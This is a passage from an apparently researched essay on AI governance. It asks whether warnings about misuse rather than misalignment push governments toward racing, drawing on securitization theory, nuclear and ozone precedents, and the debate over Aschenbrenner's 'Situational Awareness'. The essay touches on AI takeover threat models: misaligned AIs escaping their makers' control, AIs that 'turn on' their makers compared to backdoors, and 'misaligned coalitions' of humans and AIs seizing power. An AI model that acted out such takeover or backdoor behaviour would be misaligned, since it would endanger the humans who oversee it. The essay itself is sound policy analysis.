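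Yudkowsky anticipated Bensinger's worry in another remark. He said politicians would find distorted versions of his ideas more appealing than "everybody suddenly falls over dead", and gave the example "what if terrorists get the AI first?" If he was right, a speaker who never mentions misuse may still leave an audience worrying about it.

The LessWrong users disagreed about how much harm OpenAI had done. One argued that it had made coordination harder by creating a second leading lab, popularized the view that AI research should be public, and drawn in competitors by publishing its work on language models. The same user conceded that much of this would probably have happened later anyway. Others doubted that the earlier cooperation would have lasted, or thought the race was already out of control. One defended openness as a way to slow a race, since a lab that expects its competitors to publish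 is freer to stop and work on alignment. The thread doesn't settle whether OpenAI made things worse. The emails explain why the founders acted, but they can't settle the question either because they don't show what would have happened otherwise.

### Racing against a careless rival

A developer can also race without suspecting anyone of bad intentions. In *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), Scott Alexander objected that OpenAI's founders had answered the question about Dr. Evil but skipped the problem of control. He wrote that people should "cry tears of joy" if Dr. Evil could use a superintelligence, because they had no right to expect that anyone would have usable control over the first one. He thought the important race was between "Dr. Good", who tests an AI for as long as it takes, and "Dr. Amoral", who doesn't worry about safety and wants to finish first. Publishing the research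 would let Dr. Amoral skip the testing. But Alexander also saw that Dr. Good might feel forced to hurry, and guessed that OpenAI was this kind of desperate act.

Someone emailed Musk the essay in January 2016. Sutskever summarized its concern as the risk of making it easy for "someone unscrupulous" to build an unsafe AI, and replied that OpenAI would share less of its science as AI came closer. His summary described someone more like a bad actor than the careless developer in the essay.

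Musk's account of his motives also mixes the two. Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google* reports his April 2026 testimony that he got the idea for OpenAI after an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "speciesist for being pro-human". By this account, Musk feared an owner who cared too little about humans, though not necessarily one who wanted to harm them. He had reason to describe his motives favorably, because he was testifying in his own lawsuit, which the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reported he lost.

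The earlier worked example can include a careless rival. Suppose a country has no enmity, so it values a rival's working AI as highly as its own, but gives the rival only a 50 percent chance of aligning it. Its own chance is still 85 percent if it races and 95 percent if it holds back. Racing is then worth

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.78,

and holding back is worth

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68.

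The country races, and would do so whenever it put the rival's chance below 75 percent. A halt is still worth only 0.5.

A warning about misalignment can cause a race if listeners take it to mean that only careless developers will lose control. If they instead believe that nobody knows how to keep control, a halt is by far the best choice, as it was for the pessimist in the original example. Pessimists therefore have a reason to be careful about how they describe misalignment too, since praising one lab as safer than the others could encourage that lab to hurry.

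### Whether the distinction matters for governance

Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment, which would change the question. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, he argued that misusing an AI agent will increasingly mean telling it to do something by itself. After that instruction, the process looks much like an AI doing the same thing for its own reasons. Many technical defenses also overlap. For example, detecting an AI that would suddenly turn on its makers is much like detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted to change an AI's behavior.

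Ngo thought it matters more for governance which actors are involved. He noted that militaries have probably built most of the worst bioweapons, though people often discuss AI-assisted bioweapons as a danger from terrorists and conclude that companies should not release their models openly. Militaries will have powerful AI whether or not companies release it, so open models might help the defenders. The threat from misalignment varies in a similar way, since a misaligned AI on one server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one deployed throughout a major military.

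He therefore suggested talking about a "misaligned coalition", meaning a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. He said outsiders usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge. People worry about AI spreading too widely if they fear small coalitions, and about too much power in one place if they fear large ones.

If Ngo is right, a pessimist who warns about misalignment instead of misuse may be changing the wrong part of the message. Warnings about terrorists and about rogue AIs on obscure servers both make central control look attractive, and a government could offer its own AGI project as the way to provide it. A warning about large actors would apply to that project too. But such a warning can still lead to racing. OpenAI's founders feared a large actor and responded by competing with it.

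But who is in charge inside the coalition matters to a government deciding whether to race to build superintelligence, because it gains nothing by winning if its own AI then takes over. People trying to stop a dangerous group may not need to know who is in charge of it. The word "illegitimately" may also let a government exempt itself, since few governments consider their own pursuit of power illegitimate. Ngo's scheme is useful for designing defenses, but Bensinger's reason for telling governments that they could lose control themselves still holds.

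### What fear of misuse adds

A country may race because it thinks its rival is careless about safety or because it fears what the rival would do with a working AI. Better safety work by the rival can remove only the first reason. The table uses the same chances as before that the country aligns its own AI, but varies how the country views its rival.

| View of the rival | Enmity | Rival's chance of alignment | Racing | Holding back |
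|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning but careless | 0 | 50% | **0.78** | 0.68 |
| Well-meaning and careful | 0 | 95% | 0.87 | **0.95** |
| Dreaded and careless | 0.9 | 50% | **0.69** | 0.41 |
| Dreaded and careful | 0.9 | 95% | **0.70** | 0.44 |

Shared safety research, inspections or common standards could make a careless rival careful. A country without enmity would then hold back from racing, while one with high enmity would act almost as before. If the rival might want to do something worse than a disaster, such as set up a permanent tyranny, helping it with alignment would even be harmful. Framing the danger as misuse therefore weakens the case for Grace's suggestion of making the other side's AI safer.

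A country may not believe a rival's assurances about safety, and no inspection would have reassured Musk about Page's opinion of humanity. But a careless rival can take steps to reduce the fear it causes without giving up its AI.

Fear about who controls AI can also outlast the original rival. OpenAI (2024) recounts that in 2017 Musk demanded majority ownership and absolute control of a planned for-profit company, and that his co-founders refused to give him unilateral control. OpenAI is a litigant, and its account is disputed. Musk left in 2018, and Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*, reported the launch of his own AI company, xAI. A few months earlier, the blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #2* that Musk was alarmed about AI again and wanted to compete with OpenAI because ChatGPT was "too woke". Making ChatGPT follow its makers' intentions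 more closely would not have resolved that complaint.

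## How a danger becomes a matter of national security

Governments treat most dangers as ordinary problems. About 42,000 people died on American roads in 2001, and officials went on weighing road safety against cost and convenience. The attacks of September 11 killed about 3,000 people, and within seven weeks the US had gone to war and given its police and intelligence agencies new surveillance powers. The number of deaths can't explain the difference in response. Political scientists call the shift from ordinary politics to emergency measures securitization, and Bensinger's worry is in effect a prediction about how that shift will happen with AI.

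### Speaker, threat and audience

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Suppose a defense minister tells parliament that a neighboring country's AI will soon be able to shut down the power grid, and asks for authority to take over private data centers. In this example, the minister is the speaker, the country is the "referent object" (the thing to be protected), the neighbor's AI is the threat, parliament is the audience, and taking over the data centers is the emergency measure. The minister's request is a "securitizing move", and the issue is securitized only if parliament accepts that the country's survival is at stake and grants the authority.

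The threat doesn't have to be military. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that the book also covers threats to the environment, the economy, society and the political order. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes the book's comparison between calling something a security issue and making a bet or naming a ship. In each case, saying the words performs an act as well as describing it. Even a real danger becomes an emergency only when someone persuades an audience to treat it as one.

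A forum comment or a MIRI document is therefore at most a securitizing move. Officials might accept its claim that superintelligence would be enormously powerful but decide that the thing to protect is their own country. The audience may also be very small. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) points out that security agencies can classify information and restrict who takes part in AI programs, which gives them unusual control over how others see the issue. For a secret project, the only audience that matters might be a few legislators with security clearances.

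Buzan and his co-authors generally regarded securitization as a failure to handle an issue through normal politics. Alignment pessimists can't object to it on those grounds, because the worldwide halt that MIRI wants would itself be an emergency measure. The pessimists need governments to see AI as a threat to everyone's survival rather than mainly as a threat from rival countries.

### Protecting humanity instead of the nation

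In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) acknowledged that their theory had mainly dealt with states and similar groups, which treat one another as friends or enemies. They added the idea of macrosecuritization, in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state. It can be a bloc, as when Cold War leaders spoke of defending the West, or all of humanity. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, spoke for all of humanity in June 1946 when he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

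Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, used this idea to ask why states so often fail to act against dangers to everyone. His University of Toronto dissertation compared ten attempts to get states to take emergency action on humanity's behalf. He counted an attempt as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the issue had called it a threat to humanity's existence and proposed a solution, but states did not do enough to reduce or remove the danger.

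By this standard, four attempts succeeded at least in part. They concerned the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer, and nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block out sunlight. The six that failed concerned international control of atomic energy, the abolition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later campaign over a "climate emergency", biodiversity loss, and AI. His verdict on AI came before most government action on it.

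In his dissertation's abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears argues that the outcome depends on the great powers because nobody has the authority to act for humanity as a government acts for a country. Their leaders hear one account in which the danger threatens everybody and calls for mutual restraint, and a competing one in which the threat is a foreign country and calls for national strength. Sears found that attempts to protect humanity fail when the national account prevails among the great powers and fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the shared danger. Critics later used this finding against Aschenbrenner's essays.

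Sears thought the winning account depends on how stable the balance of power is, how strong the domestic advocates are and what they want, and what leaders believe about the threat. An organization like MIRI has no influence over the balance of power, but it can hope to change what leaders believe.

This evidence is suggestive, but there are only ten cases, and Sears examined just three in depth: atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. The scoring is also open to dispute. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, asked in *Nathan Sears* (2023) whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons program in history. The reasoning could also be circular. If an observer decides that the national account has won *because* states are racing, the account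 can't explain the race. To avoid this, the observer has to identify the winning account before seeing what states do.

*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) offers another explanation for the failures over nuclear weapons and climate change. It traces them to the way the system of states treats time, since a warning about the end of humanity implies that its time could run out. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) questions how separate national security is from the security of humanity. No nation would survive the end of humanity, and Lewis-Jones thinks policies to protect humanity will succeed only if states see them as serving their own security. If he is right, a warning that a government could lose control of its own AI may work even on a government that cares only about its own country.

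### The bomb and the ozone layer

American officials seriously considered giving up the atomic bomb. In July 1944, a year before the first test, the physicist Niels Bohr wrote a memorandum urging President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating joint control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how such ideas became official policy within two years.

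In March 1946, a State Department committee advised by Robert Oppenheimer completed the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. It proposed a UN authority that would own the world's raw material for bombs and take over all atomic work with military uses. The authority would spread its plants among different countries so that no single country would have them all if the agreement collapsed.

President Truman then chose Baruch, a financier, to represent the US, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch made the plan much harsher by removing the veto the Soviet Union would have had over punishments and requiring a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, while the US kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected that the secrecy of their scientific progress and uranium supplies gave the Soviets their only two bargaining advantages, and that the US was asking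 them to reveal both before it decided whether to go through with a deal.

The Soviet counterproposal was just as one-sided. It would have required countries to destroy all atomic weapons within three months, at a time when only the US had any, and would have left each country to punish its own violators. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating mostly for propaganda. In December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

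Baruch appealed to all of humanity when he told the commission that "We must elect World Peace or World Destruction" (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). Yet Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". A government can speak for humanity while protecting its own nation, so the terms it offers are better evidence of its priorities than its speeches. The same is true of governments that talk about AI and human extinction.

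The ozone case went very differently. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of CFCs, and they later tightened the agreement to phase them out. The US and the Soviet Union both joined despite the Cold War, and eventually every member of the UN did.

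Giving up CFCs was much easier than giving up nuclear weapons. No country gained a military advantage by keeping them, and manufacturers could develop substitutes. Poorer countries got extra time and, later, money to help them switch. Above all, nobody could use ozone loss against an enemy, so leaders had little reason to see a foreign power as the danger. The case is evidence that great powers can agree on restraint when they have little to lose, but it is much weaker evidence of what they will do when restraint means giving up a decisive weapon.

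If nobody can control a superintelligence, as Bensinger forecasts, it would be more like CFCs than the bomb, because it would harm everyone, including its makers. It would be more like the bomb if it obeyed its owner. But even a government that accepts the forecast faces a problem that didn't arise with ozone, because weaker AI systems are useful and people can control them. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* quotes an image from a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark without knowing which rung is the top one. Each rung earns them five times as much money, until someone reaches the top and the ladder explodes, killing everyone.

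### What people name as the threat from AI

Speakers who agree that advanced AI endangers survival can still disagree about what the threat is. Their answers suggest different responses:

| The threat, as the speaker names it | Natural response | What it asks of leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists or criminals | Restricted access | Keep models closed, screen users, prevent theft |
| A rival state | Getting ahead | Build faster and keep technology from the rival |
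| The AI itself | Restraint by everyone | Slow down or stop, and accept inspection |

A misuse framing covers both terrorists and rival states, and the responses to them partly conflict. Some measures help against both. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, lists proposals to secure model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, which would protect them from both criminals and foreign spies. But a government worried about terrorists will want a developer to spend months checking whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, while one worried about a rival state will see that delay as helping the rival.

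The two fears also have opposite effects on diplomacy. Terrorists with a pathogen would threaten both Washington and Beijing, so both have a reason to share methods for stopping them. If each sees the other as the threat, sharing those methods looks suspicious. A speaker who says only "bad actors" leaves the audience to decide which fear is meant, and officials who already distrust China will probably think of China.

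Bensinger's worry is therefore strongest when the bad actor is a state. It applies less to a warning about terrorists, though the difference is smaller than the table suggests. Campos's argument for a defensive AGI begins with the threat of terrorists but still leads to a race. Restricting access can also succeed without slowing the countries that already have the technology. Sears counted efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons as a success, yet the superpowers kept building them until the world had well over 50,000. An AI policy with the same result would keep powerful models away from most people but do little to reassure an alignment pessimist, because the leading developers would continue toward superintelligence.

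Biological weapons are a better precedent for restraint. In 1969 President Nixon renounced them, and one argument for doing so was that the US had more to lose than to gain if such cheap weapons spread. Fear of other countries' weapons led the strongest country to give up its own program and support a ban. But the US could take this risk because it already had nuclear weapons. A country that gave up superintelligence would have no equivalent to fall back on if its rivals didn't give it up too.

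Calling the AI itself the threat encourages restraint only if listeners don't blame the danger solely on careless rivals. Restraint by everyone also has its own dangers, because a body strong enough to enforce a worldwide halt would hold a great deal of power. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) raised this kind of concern about Sears's earlier work, asking whether it would safeguard humanity or "globalise power".

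A country's institutions also affect how it responds to a threat. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compared the US, the EU and China and concluded that all three treat AI as a security issue but act on it through their own institutions. Officials in China, for example, treat threats from AI as challenges to social stability and national development, which leads to broad state regulation. That fear is about domestic order, so it doesn't fit any row of the table. A warning that encourages racing in one country might therefore encourage censorship or licensing in another.

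### Whether rivalry comes first

A skeptic could reply that states race because they are rivals and the technology is valuable, and that their leaders then choose language that fits. If so, Bensinger's choice of message hardly matters.

The atomic case strongly supports this objection. Zaidi and Dafoe judged that the failure of international control was "overdetermined", meaning several causes were each enough to produce it. After August 1945, Stalin was fully committed to building his own bomb. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed secrets he considered vital to Soviet survival. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb for defense and as a bargaining tool, and they expected the Soviets to take many years to catch up. Clearer thinking and better-informed policy would probably not have been enough to secure international control. Andrei Gromyko,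 who presented the Soviet counterproposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe warned against relying too heavily on the outcome of a single episode. Other agreements suggest that rivalry alone doesn't determine whether states cooperate. During the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, ban biological weapons and protect the ozone layer. Belfield suggested adding their limits on ballistic missile defenses to this list. They were rivals throughout, so something else must explain why they cooperated in these cases and not in 1946. Much of the reason was probably that they had little to give up, which is still a material explanation, though a different one from rivalry.

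Securitization theory allows for material facts. Stritzel (2007) describes how its founders added "facilitating conditions" that make an audience more likely to accept a claim that something is a security threat. These include the speaker's authority and features of the threat, such as tanks at the border or a history of hostility. *High vs. Low AGI* likewise describes how competition between the US and China makes audiences receptive to talk of AI as a security issue. Real military uses would make such talk more convincing, whatever anyone intended.

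Warnings may have the most influence early, before leaders have made up their minds. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* summarizes a 2026 journal article that builds on Sears. When nuclear weapons were new, there was no agreement that they threatened humanity's existence. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had built their defenses around the weapons and could not easily give them up. According to the article, AI may follow the same path. This supports warning early, but an early warning will not work if a leader whose cooperation is needed ignores it, as Stalin seems to have done.

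The danger from AI is also less visible than the danger from the bomb. After Hiroshima, nobody needed a theory to know what an atomic bomb could do. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the risk of AI accidents is more subtle and depends more on theory, and that it can sound far-fetched. Officials can easily imagine what a rival could do with a powerful weapon, but they may never believe that their own AI could escape control unless someone persuades them. If so, a warning about a rival's misuse may add little to a rivalry that already exists. It may do more harm by drawing officials' attention away from the danger they are less likely to think of themselves.

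## The 2024 case for a government AGI project and the answers to it

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is one of the most thorough warnings to American officials about a rival's AI. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI much smarter than people, until the company fired him that April over an alleged leak. He says he leaked nothing important and that OpenAI had other reasons for firing him. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), found the 165-page series useful but noted that it relies on "lots of speculation and projection". By then Aschenbrenner was running an investment firm focused on AGI.

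Aschenbrenner knew the alignment problem well and warned about it at length. He still concluded that the United States must build superintelligence first, so his argument can't be explained by ignorance of misalignment.

### The argument for "The Project"

The argument starts from a forecast by Aschenbrenner, who called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in his own summary of the series. He judged that OpenAI's models had gone from a preschooler's ability with GPT-2 to a smart high-schooler's with GPT-4, and he expected computing power and algorithms to keep improving at a similar pace. AGI would then speed up AI development by doing the work of AI researchers, a process he calls an intelligence explosion. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a condensed version on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts vastly superhuman AI about a year after AGI.

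In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that it would matter who built superintelligence first. He compared the advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology and beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists could do decades of weapons research in a few years. If the intelligence explosion was fast, a lead of a few months might be enough. He also expected the leader to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, for example with swarms of mouse-sized drones.

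He didn't think America's lead was safe. In the previous decade, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the whole US has, so it could probably build bigger data centers. Spies could also easily get into American AI labs, where they might steal the algorithms or, worse, the weights of a finished AGI. With the weights, China could start its own intelligence explosion and, if it took fewer precautions, overtake the US.

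Stolen weights might also reach North Korea, Iran or terrorists. North Korea already has a biological weapons program, and Aschenbrenner guessed that it was limited mainly by how much a small circle of top scientists could do. Millions of superintelligent AI scientists would remove that limit.

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner concluded that Washington would take charge of AGI development. "No startup can handle superintelligence," he wrote, comparing reliance on a San Francisco company to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expected officials to react late and then quickly, as they had in March 2020, when Congress took only weeks to approve covid spending worth more than a tenth of GDP. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading labs would more or less voluntarily merge, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power.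 The government would not necessarily own the result. He thought its relationship with the labs might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing, and he suggested that the Senate confirm the key officials.

Aschenbrenner also argued that a long lead would give the US time for safety. In a close race, he expected each side to rush through the intelligence explosion for fear of the other. A two-month lead would leave the US no margin for safety. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months at a dangerous moment, or give much of its computing power to alignment research. Once China could see that it was going to lose, the US would offer it a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference. In return, China would accept safety rules and give up its own superintelligence project.

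Aschenbrenner therefore wanted a lead partly so that the US could slow down without falling behind. After reading a draft critique by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, he confirmed that he was not simply saying America should do everything in its power to win.

### What fear of misuse contributes

Fear of misuse appears throughout the argument, but the feared person changes, and so does the remedy:

| Who might misuse superintelligence | What Aschenbrenner feared | What he wanted |
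|---|---|---|
| China's rulers | Conquest and a permanent dictatorship | A long American lead |
| Rogue states and terrorists | New biological and other weapons | Locked-down labs and a nonproliferation regime |
| Heads of AI companies | A coup against the US government | A government chain of command |

Of the three fears, only the fear of China is a reason to move faster. Security against North Korean thieves and rules to stop a chief executive from seizing power would be worthwhile even if American labs slowed down drastically. But a single government project seems to address all three fears, so it appeals even to officials who share only one of them.

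Taking what he called the historical view, Aschenbrenner also wrote that the greatest existential risk from AGI is misuse, because AGI will let people develop "extraordinary new means of mass death".

Yet even a reader with no suspicions about Chinese intentions could find a reason to race in the series. Aschenbrenner wrote that if thieves had the weights, American precautions wouldn't matter, because everyone would depend on the precautions taken in China and North Korea. The same fear of a careless rival made even the country without enmity race in the earlier example. Aschenbrenner also had a safety argument for the Project that doesn't involve other countries. Private labs compete with one another, so none can easily pause alone, whereas a merged project could.

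His assumption that a lead would improve safety relies on optimism about alignment. He called the control of much smarter AI an unsolved but solvable problem, and he expected AI systems to do much of the research themselves. According to a LessWrong commenter, he had put the chance of doom at 5 percent the year before. Still, he called "muddling through" in some sense a terrible plan, though perhaps the only one available. A two-year lead helps safety only if two more years of work might determine whether alignment succeeds, and alignment pessimists doubt that.

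### Amodei's coalition and Tegmark's reply

Four months later, Dario Amodei proposed a similar strategy that did not put the work in one government lab. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is mostly about the good AI could do, suggested an "entente" of democracies. Its members would secure their supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported them. Eventually, their adversaries would find it better to accept the same terms than to keep competing. Amodei offered this as his current guess at the best approach.

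Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that people were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the coalition would be running a suicide race that nobody could win. He wanted each country to impose binding safety standards on its own companies while they kept developing controllable AI tools. He thought the US and China would hold back from uncontrollable AGI out of self-interest, and could then cooperate to stop anyone else from building it.

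Tegmark's plan is easier to start than a negotiated halt because it doesn't have to begin with a treaty. But it requires both governments to believe that they couldn't control AGI, since a government that thought it could would see its rival's restraint as an opportunity.

### Bensinger's case for a halt

Some critics disputed the forecast. Kannegieter (2024) argued in Lawfare that the case for imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. A LessWrong commenter thought the weakest part was the idea that models would improve by using much more computation before answering. In December 2024, after OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model, he conceded that this did seem to work. The best-known pessimists didn't object to the date. Yudkowsky thought AGI by 2027 was plausible because nobody knew enough to rule it out, though he rejected the argument from extrapolating straight lines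 on a graph.

Rob Bensinger, whose worry about misuse talk appeared in the MIRI thread five months earlier, agreed with much of what Aschenbrenner said. He thought superintelligence was probably 5 to 15 years away and could kill everyone, and that AI companies were not serious about the danger and urgently needed better security. He also praised Aschenbrenner for speaking candidly. But he thought Aschenbrenner had badly misjudged whether people could control such systems. He wrote that superintelligence was a national security issue, but only in the way that a newly discovered method for building a doomsday device would be.

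Bensinger therefore accepted the language of national security but named the AI itself as the threat, whoever built it. He wanted the US to lead an international alliance to ban smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. For governments that weren't ready to go that far, he suggested confining frontier development to a small number of computing clusters, with the same monitoring for everyone and no exceptions for governments. The monitors would forbid catastrophically dangerous uses, including misuse, so a country could take misuse seriously without casting itself as the "Good Guys".

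In the discussion below his response, Bensinger argued that a ban was more practical than the Project. The Project would need major scientific breakthroughs within a few years, in a field that had moved more slowly than forecasters expected. A huge bureaucracy would also have to get a long series of technical decisions right, which he compared to opening a thirty-digit combination lock. Even if the Project succeeded, superintelligence might be cheaper to train than Aschenbrenner expected, and the American monopoly would fail. A ban only requires governments to prohibit something, which they do routinely. Bensinger also found it strange to imagine that a government wise enough to see the danger coming would be reckless enough to build superintelligence anyway.

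His comparison is a little too favorable to the ban. Governments often ban things, but they rarely agree to give up a technology that many of them expect to be enormously valuable. A commenter defending Aschenbrenner's view said that "get everyone to agree with me" is the first step of many terrible plans, and pointed out that Bensinger's plan starts with convincing every important government that doom is likely.

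The same commenter said the disagreement depends mainly on how likely doom is, contrasting Aschenbrenner's 5 percent with about 90 percent for MIRI. If a treaty prevents disaster when it holds and guarantees disaster when it fails, someone who gives the Project a 95 percent chance of going well should choose a treaty only if it is more than 95 percent likely to hold, while for someone who gives the Project a 10 percent chance, the treaty need only be more than 10 percent likely to hold. These assumptions are crude, but people who agree on a treaty's chances can still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about alignment.

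Another commenter wrote that many policymakers had heard mainly about misuse and about chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and that their usual first thought about a dangerous technology was that the US should get it first. This is the inference Bensinger had predicted, though it is one person's impression and includes no examples. The commenter wanted pessimists to explain misalignment to officials and to draw up a detailed international plan, including who would run the new institutions and what would happen if the US and China disagreed.

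### How much worse a Chinese victory would be

Aschenbrenner wrote that he didn't know what China's leaders intended. He feared that superintelligence could make any dictatorship permanent, because a ruler with robot police and near-perfect lie detection would have no coup or uprising to worry about. In a podcast interview quoted by Dubach (2026) in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Aschenbrenner described the stakes as "whether liberal democracy survives, whether the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] survives".

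Mowshowitz thought this exaggerated the difference between an American and a Chinese victory, provided the winner kept control of its AI. He reasoned that dictators do much of their harm because they fear losing power or lack resources, and a dictator with superintelligence would have neither problem. He thought there was about a 25 percent chance that a Chinese victory would be a dystopia when an American one wouldn't be. Commenters on his post disagreed. One thought that most Chinese leaders care about power for its own sake and use ideology for show. Another feared that China would treat the West as the US had treated Native Americans.

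If a dystopia is worth nothing and every other Chinese victory is worth as much as an American one, Mowshowitz's estimate gives an enmity of 0.25. In the earlier worked example, racing and holding back came out equal at that level for a country that expects alignment to work. His real enmity was probably higher, because he also preferred an American victory in general. He still thought pushing for AGI faster was a mistake, mostly because he put the chance of alignment much lower than the country in the example does. He favored better security whether or not AGI was near.

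Someone could agree with Mowshowitz about alignment and still fear a Chinese victory as much as Aschenbrenner did. That person's choice would depend on how likely a halt was, as in the worked example.

### The dispute over treaties

Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that the American and Chinese governments would take the danger seriously only once they believed superintelligence was near. By then they would also believe that a country a few months behind might stay behind forever. Each would be tempted to "break out" by starting a secret crash program and would fear that the other was doing the same.

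Aschenbrenner contrasted this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left the US and the Soviet Union with thousands of weapons each. A country that cheated by building more would have gained little, because both sides could still destroy each other. But if nobody had nuclear weapons, the first country to build some could threaten everyone else. He thought an agreement not to build superintelligence would be unstable in the same way. He cited the naval limits set after the First World War, which broke down while technology was changing quickly. He also noted that climate treaties had gone poorly, though he considered climate change a much easier problem.

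This reasoning assumes that a country that breaks out gets a weapon it can use. One commenter on Bensinger's response noted that governments could "wake up" to different things. If both became convinced that nobody could control superintelligence, the prospects for a treaty would be very good. Breaking out would then only bring disaster sooner, as in Grace's game where building AI makes even the builder worse off. But both governments would have to be convinced, and each would have to know that the other was, because a leader who privately believed that his own scientists could control superintelligence would still be tempted to break out.

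A treaty would therefore need inspections. Mowshowitz thought these might be possible because training advanced AI takes huge, expensive data centers, which are hard to hide. He thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that an agreement could in theory be made stable. He was less hopeful about the politics, and guessed there was a 20 percent chance that a good deal existed and the two sides would recognize it.

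The commenter who defended Aschenbrenner pointed out that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a halt, so even a brief loss of political will could quickly lead to catastrophe. The inspectors' job would also get harder if better algorithms made superintelligence possible in a smaller data center, because they would have to search for many more sites. These problems are serious for a halt that has to last for decades and much less so for one that lasts a few years, but a short halt helps only if alignment researchers can use the time well.

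In *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), Gideon Futerman suggested that an agreement on AI might be easier to reach than one on atomic weapons was in 1946, when the US already had the bomb. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to give up a weapon or catch up first. Neither side can be sure of winning a race.

Futerman also argued that Aschenbrenner's claim about nuclear weapons was a reason against the Project. A country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack first. If the US could really disarm China with superintelligence, and China knew that the US was close, the Project might start a war. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous", but he thought a healthy lead would make the situation safer. Futerman thought the same danger could persuade both countries not to pursue the technology. A commenter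 doubted that the technology would work as described, since a tiny drone can't carry much of a battery, but a government that wrongly believed it would work could still attack.

Richard Ngo, who had worked with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, thought a reckless US-China race was much less inevitable than the series suggested. The countries were not yet in a second Cold War, and he thought that as events became stranger and leaders more stressed, they might come to feel that "we're all riding the same tiger". A commenter objected that Washington had treated China as an adversary since about 2010, and that China wouldn't give in just because it was behind in AI. The rivalry is real, but rivals can still reach agreements, as the superpowers sometimes did during the Cold War.

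Aschenbrenner expected an agreement eventually. In the podcast interview, he suggested that once the US had a huge computing cluster and was clearly going to win, it could negotiate a slowdown with China. He therefore trusted diplomacy only when it was backed by overwhelming strength. But the stronger the US became, the more China would have to trust American promises, and the more reason China would have to act before the US was ready to negotiate.

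### Whether the US would spend its lead

The safety case for the Project depends on officials slowing down after they get ahead. Futerman doubted that they would. The government would have to convince itself that national survival depended on superintelligence before it could build a lead, and the same officials would then have to set that belief aside to use the lead for safety.

He gave two examples of security officials racing without a real rival close behind. Fear of a "missile gap" drove American policy early in the Cold War, although the Soviet Union wasn't ahead. The Manhattan Project continued after the Nazi bomb project had failed. The second case is especially relevant because Aschenbrenner took the Manhattan Project as his model. But it doesn't prove that officials can never slow down, because the US was still at war with Japan and few of those in charge thought the bomb endangered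 the people building it.

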